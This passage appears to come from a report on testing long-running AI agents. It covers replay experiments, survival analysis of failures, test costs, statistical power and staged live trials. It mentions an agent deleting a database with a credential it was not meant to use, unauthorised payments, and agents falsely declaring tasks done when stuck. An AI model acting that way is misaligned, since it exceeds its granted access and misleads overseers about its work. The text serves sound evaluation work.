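A test of extended behaviour needs two versions that differ only in the suspected cause. For the PocketOS deletion, both versions would give the agent a routine job and a credential that doesn't work. One version would also include a second credential, unrelated to the job, that could be used to delete the database. If the agent deleted the database in 6 of 20 runs with the second credential and in none of 20 without it, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

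A single reconstruction isn't enough, because a replay without misconduct may mean only that the agent chose differently that time. OpenAI notes that its own replays don't always reproduce the original misconduct, because the model's choices are partly random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect.

Tests based on past incidents cover only failures that have already happened. They also lose value once developers train on them, so a laboratory should reserve some incidents for testing.

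### When failures happen

A single success rate combines sessions that failed in the first hour with sessions that failed on the last day. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool of survival analysis, keeps them apart and makes use of sessions that ended before anything went wrong:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of sessions still running without a failure at the start of period $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that first fail during it. Suppose 100 sessions start. Ten fail in the first hour, 40 others end without a failure at the end of that hour, and ten of the remaining 50 fail in the second hour. The overall failure rate is 20%. The estimated probability of running for two hours without a failure is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$, so the estimated risk of failing within two hours is 28%. The hazard also doubled, from 10% in the first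 hour to 20% in the second, which the overall rate doesn't show.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to runs of up to 20 steps. It also fits a regression that estimates how the model and the experimental condition change the hazard at each step. The same regression could estimate the effects of length, surfaces and compaction in Nadia's test.

The estimate assumes that sessions that ended were no riskier than those that continued. An agent violates this assumption when it declares a task done because it is stuck, so the tester should count a premature stop as a failure. The result also depends on whether the tester stops the clock at the root cause of a failure or at its first visible sign, which may come much later. If the tester knows the correct value at every step, the root cause is the better choice.

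A curve of success rate against task length shows the overall decline, but it can't replace this record because each point may come from different tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% on longer ones, before rising to 52.1% on the longest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves in general what Ord had pointed out, that curves of the kind METR fits can't reveal whether the hazard falls as an agent works on a task. Repeated runs add the missing information. If the hazard within tasks follows a Weibull curve with shape $k$, and difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, then

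$$m_2(t) = S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length $t$, and $m_2(t)$ is the chance that two independent runs of the same task both succeed. With a constant hazard ($k=1$), two runs of one-hour tasks both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. With a rising hazard, the two curves lie closer together.

Zhao's estimates for five frontier models in METR's older data are evidence that the hazard rises, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves had suggested. In the newer data, whether it rises depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise could also occur because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can settle the question. The crossed design uses two lengths, and adding a third, with the subtask on Wednesday, would help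 to show when the decline begins.

Zhao also warns that runs launched together may share a fault, such as a slow server. Their results then agree too often, which makes the hazard seem to rise. The tester should therefore spread the repeats over different days.

### Size and cost

With 40 tasks like the timber invoice, four conditions and five repeats, the test has 800 runs. In June, *OSWorld 2.0* reported an average cost per task of about $25.50 for GPT-5.5 and up to $76.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. At those prices, 800 runs would cost between $20,400 and $60,880.

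This is only a first estimate, because the runs differ in length. If a short run costs a tenth as much as an OSWorld 2.0 task, and each of the five sessions in a long run costs as much as a full task, the total is between $52,000 and $155,000, almost all of it for the long runs.

Copying the desktop would make the test much cheaper. If the tester ran each of the 80 different long weeks once and made five copies of the desktop just before the critical subtask, the total cost would fall to between $12,000 and $37,000. The subtask would cost somewhat more in the copies, since the agent has to process a longer history. Each long condition would still have 200 results, but they would come from only 40 separate weeks, so the tester would learn less about how a week's history affects the agent.

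With 800 separate runs and the success rates in the example, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an average length effect of about 8 points. An interaction would have to be about 16 points to be detected as often, because its standard error is twice as large. The test has about a 70% chance of detecting the 14-point interaction in the example. These figures assume that the effects are about the same for every task. If they vary, adding tasks helps more than adding repeats.

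Rare failures are much harder to detect. If none of the 200 runs in a condition fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, by the same rule of three as before. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment in one run in 1,000, there is only an 18% chance that it will do so at least once in those 200 runs.

Comparing the rates of rare failures takes even more runs. With 400 short and 400 long runs, the test would have 80% power to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to about 4%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each kind. The long runs alone would cost between $59,000 and $176,000, even with only one session each.

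Repeating the same tasks doesn't help find a failure that only certain other tasks trigger. If only one in 200 office tasks triggers it, a random sample of 40 has an 18% chance of including such a task, however often the tester repeats the sample.

### Realism and repeatability

A realistic session needs an environment that changes, which makes exact replay difficult. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* shows how live websites can make a test unreliable. In AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of the 23 recorded failures came from broken tasks, for example because a search engine was down or a site required visitors to prove they were human. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 recorded failures in WorkArena, where scripts check the records of a business system. One compromise is to script the changes, as in Nadia's week, and keep everything else fixed.

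Simulated services leave out real people. Nadia's simulated supplier sends one corrected invoice at the right moment, but a real supplier might phone, send the correction to the wrong person or dispute the order. A closed test also leaves out strangers, who can act on what an agent publishes.

Only a live trial includes all this, but it can do real harm. *Darwin Mobile Agent* points out that resetting a phone doesn't remove a social media post, because the post exists outside the phone. A tester can reduce the risk by giving the agent a bank account with little money in it and holding outgoing messages until a person has read them. But this review and the delay it causes make the trial less like ordinary use.

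### Short tests first

Short tests are still the best place to start. If a short run costs a tenth of what GPT-5.5 costs per OSWorld 2.0 task, $20,400 buys 8,000 runs, and if none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.04% per run. When a run fails, a person can read the thirty or so steps, change one detail and try again. Short tests can also reveal errors that don't depend on a long session, such as copying the wrong amount into a form on a fresh machine.

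It is sensible to start with thousands of short runs on one surface, then move to short runs that pass data between two. The next tests should start from prepared states, such as an almost full context, a cluttered folder, an expired login or the remains of a known incident. Developers can also use stitched histories and forced compaction at this stage, because these tests need few resources and can reveal within minutes that the agent has lost a rule. Developers should fix the problems they find before running longer tests.

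The tester then uses the crossed design to find out whether session length, surfaces or their combination still causes failures. The first runs can use copies of the desktop, which take fewer resources than separate full weeks. The tester adds full weeks if the copies point to a problem or if the agent will work unattended. The last step is a limited live trial, in which a person approves every irreversible action and a monitor reads the whole session. If the trial produces a new failure, the tester can copy the state from just before it and turn the failure into another short test.
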